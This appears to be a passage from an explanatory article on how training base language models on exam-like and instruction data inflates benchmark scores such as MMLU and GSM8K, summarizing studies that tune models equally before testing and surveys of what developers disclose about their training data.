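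- Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering.
- Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing benchmark scores. A mixture with more exam-like text is likely to win such a comparison, even if nobody added that text on purpose.

The Chinese video company Bilibili measured how much instruction data can change a base model's scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe two training runs that started from the same partly trained model with 1.9 billion parameters. Both continued for 50,000 steps on natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias, but one run also included 7% instruction data. HumanEval is a programming test, and all scores are percentages:

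| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 |

Most scores rose sharply, and the GSM8K score more than doubled. Both sets of scores still count as base-model results. The gains on ARC may partly reflect a change of scoring rule. Li and colleagues score ARC and HellaSwag both by option text and by letter and report the higher result, so once a model has learned to use letters, its reported score can switch from one rule to the other.

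Small models don't necessarily pick up the lettered format from ordinary text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports an MMLU letter score of 26.9%, barely above chance, for OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining but before the final "mid-training" stage.

### Practice questions and leaked questions

Training on the test task is different from a leak, in which the test's own questions and answers end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes one sign of a leak. Base models often invent further questions after a few-shot prompt, but some, such as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on HumanEval, wrote exact copies of test questions that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers.

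Evaluators can withhold credit for leaked questions they have detected, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does for four public base models on 20 benchmarks. They can't correct for practice this way, because practice can help with every question in the same format. Filtering the training data doesn't remove that advantage either. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 removed benchmark questions from the FLAN instruction data they used in mid-training. This guards against leaks, but the model was still trained on millions of other FLAN examples.

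Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating, and compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it too. Models have had different and mostly unknown amounts of training on the test task, which is a problem for evaluators.

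### Fifty-six base models at equal compute

To estimate the size of this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo's team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose models that Hugging Face's leaderboard classed as pretrained and whose reports gave the number of training tokens and mentioned no fine-tuning. They ran MMLU and GSM8K with the leaderboard's settings.

Larger models with more training data usually score higher, so the team first adjusted for *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. They estimated this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has far fewer parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its total is similar, at 7.2 × 10²³.

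They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

- *A* is the model's accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- *C* is its pretraining compute.
- *c*<sub>e</sub> is the point, on the logarithmic scale, at which scores start to rise above chance.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with log *C* beyond that point.
- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
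- θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- ε is the remaining variation that the equation doesn't explain.

The team chose November 2023 as the cutoff because developers' reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices in pretraining around then. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the conclusions.

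On MMLU, θ was 0.073, so if an older model scores 50%, a newer one with the same compute should score about 57%. On GSM8K, θ was 0.191, an advantage of 19 points. Both differences were statistically significant, even after the team accounted for similarity between models in the same family.

This could mean that developers had found much better ways to turn compute into knowledge and reasoning, or only that newer models had been trained on more test-like data. To test the second explanation, the team trained every model further on the same test-like data for each benchmark before evaluating it. For MMLU, this data was about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths examples (200 million tokens). Each model was trained on each dataset for three passes.

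The newer models' advantage disappeared after tuning, leaving a difference of about half a point on both tests that was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from tuning than newer ones, and some rose from chance level by more than 10 points. After tuning, the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores, almost all of it through compute.

### Creating and removing the gap

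That result fits the practice explanation, but the team also tried to produce the gap deliberately. They took older models with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one and tuned a copy of each on the practice data for one pass. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report these gaps, in percentage points:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
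| The same models, all tuned on the practice data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without one pass of practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, all tuned again | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training older models on a modest amount of test-like data thus gave them a slightly larger advantage than newer models have, and training all models on the same amount removed it. The team also trained a classifier to distinguish newer models from older ones using only their compute and score. Its accuracy was 64.6% for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to 52.2% and 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

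Two further tests changed the questions' format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag under their usual cloze scoring. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered format, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. That lead disappeared after all the models had trained on the MMLU practice set. When the team scored MMLU by cloze instead of by letter, the newer models' advantage was no longer significant.

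These results are hard to explain by knowledge alone, because what a model knows about school science doesn't depend on how the evaluator lays out the question. Leaked test questions are also unlikely to be the main cause, because newer models that had memorized the answers to ARC should have had some advantage under cloze scoring too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than because they know more.

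The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Its questions have no lettered options, so the format tests don't apply and the argument depends on the tuning experiments. Those experiments used hundreds of thousands of maths examples, which may well teach some mathematics as well as the style of answer. They show that older models can catch up with little compute, but not that the newer models lack real skill at maths.

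### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

One model family can look better than another because it was trained on more test-like data. The team compared three families that had probably seen very different amounts of it. EleutherAI trained Pythia on curated datasets that are unlikely to contain much test-like material. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which probably contains more, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining data included instruction data.

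As released, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 beat both other families at comparable compute. After equal tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Larger Pythia models had improved, but the lettered format hid this in the original scores.

Older models rose above chance on MMLU only at around 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, close to the compute used for Pythia 410M. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if it appears suddenly at a certain scale. At least on these tests, part of that suddenness seems to come from too little practice with the task.

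Tuning also changed the ranking of the 56 models. They moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU, with a maximum of 16, and by an average of 7.7 on GSM8K, with a maximum of 21. Some of these moves must be nearly tied models swapping places because of small random changes in score, but such changes are unlikely to explain a shift of 16 or 21 places.

Apparent progress also shrank. The team plotted the best score at each level of compute for models from before and after November 2023. Equal tuning reduced the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size. The newer models still benefited users in another way, because Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and is much cheaper to run.

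### Tuned models and harder tests

In an appendix on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, Dominguez-Olmedo's team found that instruction tuning only partly evened out these differences, even though all tuned models have been trained to answer requests. The newer tuned models still had a large advantage, though a smaller one than among base models. Training the models equally on the task data removed this advantage.

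Their explanation is that the developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat aimed to please users, while later developers also aimed for high benchmark scores. The prompts may have contributed too. For MMLU and GSM8K, the team used the settings from the first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard, which did not apply chat templates. A chat model trained little on plain exam prompts could therefore have lost points for the way it answered.

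The team also gave the base models five harder tests from the leaderboard's second version. Newer models led on all of them at equal compute. The practice data was the same as before, so it matched these tests less closely, and the effect of tuning varied:

| Test | Newer models' advantage after tuning |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.2 points or less |
| MuSR | 0.2 points or less |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Down 40%, to 1.5 points, no longer significant |
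| MATH, hardest problems | Down 33%, still significant |
| MMLU-Pro | Down 19%, to 2.4 points, still significant |

MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' remaining advantage fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Practice questions that match the test more closely might remove more of it. But a difference can be real without being statistically significant, and newer models may be somewhat better at the hardest questions.

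### What the adjustment assumes

The team's causal claim depends on assumptions because nobody can directly observe how much test-like data was in a model's pretraining. They assume that a model's date affects both its compute and its exposure to test-like data, and that all three affect its score. Tuning is then meant to give every model the same exposure. This works only if enough tuning makes earlier exposure stop mattering for every model, and if training on test-like data after pretraining has much the same effect as training on it during pretraining.

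Under these assumptions, two regressions separate the effects of date:

$$A_{\text{tuned}} = f(C) + \psi N + \eta + \varepsilon, \qquad A_{\text{released}} - A_{\text{tuned}} = g(C) + \phi N + b + \varepsilon'$$

Here *f* and *g* are functions of compute, η and *b* are constants, and ε and ε′ are random variation. The coefficient φ is the part of the newer models' advantage that comes from practice, and ψ is the part that comes from anything else. The estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are:

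| Effect, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through practice (φ) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Through anything else (ψ) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

On MMLU, this makes a large advantage from other causes unlikely. On GSM8K, a standard error of 3.2 points means the true value of ψ could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to +6. Newer models could therefore be several points better at maths without this study detecting it.

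Tuning probably did not make the two groups look equal by damaging the newer models. At the standard *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, tuning did lower the accuracy of some newer models, namely Qwen 2 and four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The team reduced the learning rate for these models. On MMLU, they also tried giving each newer model the best of five learning rates while leaving the older models' rates unchanged, and the estimated difference moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

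The compute needed for tuning is a practical obstacle. Tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while the evaluations took about 400. Suitable practice data may also be expensive or unavailable, and a developer may have private data that nobody else can match.

For people who plan to use a model as released, the original score is more relevant than a score after extra tuning, because they benefit from whatever practice the model had. This matters particularly for maths, where doing well on school problems is close to what a user wants. Some of the benefit may also last. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which questions with worked reasoning in the pretraining data improved a model's reasoning even after later training. The adjusted score is more useful for choosing a model to train further or comparing pretraining methods.

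### Cloze scoring as a cheaper correction

Cloze scoring largely removed the newer models' advantage on MMLU without any extra training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer it for knowledge tests when researchers want to predict a large model's performance from small ones, because cloze scores rise more smoothly with compute. They add that these tests are meant to measure knowledge more than skill at multiple choice.

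Many MMLU questions make little sense without their options, as Lee and colleagues point out. Models probably score lower on the cloze version of MMLU partly for this reason and partly because they can no longer benefit from any skill at answering with letters.

This also weakens one piece of evidence in the original study. If cloze scoring adds a lot of noise to MMLU, it could hide a difference in knowledge as well as a difference in training on test-like data. The ARC and HellaSwag results and the tuning experiments don't rely on cloze scoring of MMLU, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on this evidence. Cloze scoring is a reasonable extra check on whether one family's lead comes from skill at answering with option letters, but it is a poor replacement for the standard score on questions that require comparing options.

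### Tuning every model before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 base and tuned models on 24 benchmarks. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples. They then tested each copy without solved examples in the prompt.

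They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. Their measure is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The value of τ is 1 when two benchmarks rank all the models identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order 76% of the time, on average. After tuning, the average rose to 0.76, which corresponds to the same order for 88% of model pairs. τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

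The largest disagreements often involved NQ-Open, in which a model has to write a short answer to a factual question. Before tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th, behind a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. After tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 14th and the same GPT-2 model ranked 55th. Given its size, Qwen1.5-14B almost certainly knew more facts than GPT-2 even before tuning, so its low initial score probably came from the form of its answers.

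Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent variety in models' strengths comes from unequal preparation for the tests. A statistical analysis supports this, as one common factor explained 70% of the variation in the models' original scores and 86% after tuning. That factor rose with pretraining compute.

Better agreement doesn't necessarily make the rankings more useful, because tuning may also remove strengths, such as those from extra medical training, that matter to someone who doesn't intend to tune the model. The choice of benchmarks may also have favored the method. The team excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during tuning, such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models, and also excluded most tests that require written answers. They present tuning as an addition to ordinary evaluation and acknowledge that many newer benchmarks lack training data.

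For base models, the study suggests a check that takes much less compute. The team measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. The resulting rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. An evaluator can therefore get a rough idea of which base model has more potential without tuning any of them. The method worked less well for instruction-tuned models (0.51), because instruction tuning often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

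### What developers disclose in 2026

Evaluators could at least avoid the most misleading comparisons if developers reported how much test-like data they used, and a few do. The mid-training data for OLMo 2 included a pool of 17 billion tokens of FLAN instruction data. *Olmo 3* lists 5 billion FLAN tokens among the 100 billion in its mid-training stage, along with 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's instruction data and more than 6 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning data. Those 5 billion FLAN tokens alone are over 160 times the size of the practice set that removed the gap on MMLU.

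The base version of Olmo 3 has therefore already been trained on instruction data, so comparing it with the tuned versions probably understates the total effect of such data. Chan and colleagues accept that training base models on instruction data blurs the boundary between base and tuned models, but they still see a difference in purpose, since developers deliberately choose tuning examples that show successful replies.

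A small share of instruction data in pretraining may be enough to teach a model the multiple-choice format. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes an encoder, a type of model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing text. Instruction data made up 2.5% of its pretraining data, and its developers credit this for its ability to answer multiple-choice questions without any tuning.

Most open-weight developers disclose much less. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the pretraining documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 criteria, while the 14 whose developers also shared most of their data and code averaged 16.1. Most open-weight developers gave the amount of training data, but none gave a breakdown by domain that met the standard. Newer releases did not consistently disclose more, and DeepSeek's score fell from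 6 for its early models to 3 for V4-Flash.

None of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests. Some developers may still have checked for overlap, since the criterion gave no credit for checking only some benchmarks. Even a complete overlap report would mainly reveal test questions that had leaked into the training data. To judge how much a model was trained on test-like questions, evaluators would also need to know how much instruction data the developer used and what kinds of questions it contained.

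Bilibili released two full versions of its base model, one trained with instruction data and one without. The first averages 64.9% over six tests and the second 50.6%. That 14-point difference is about twice the gap between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B on the same tests.
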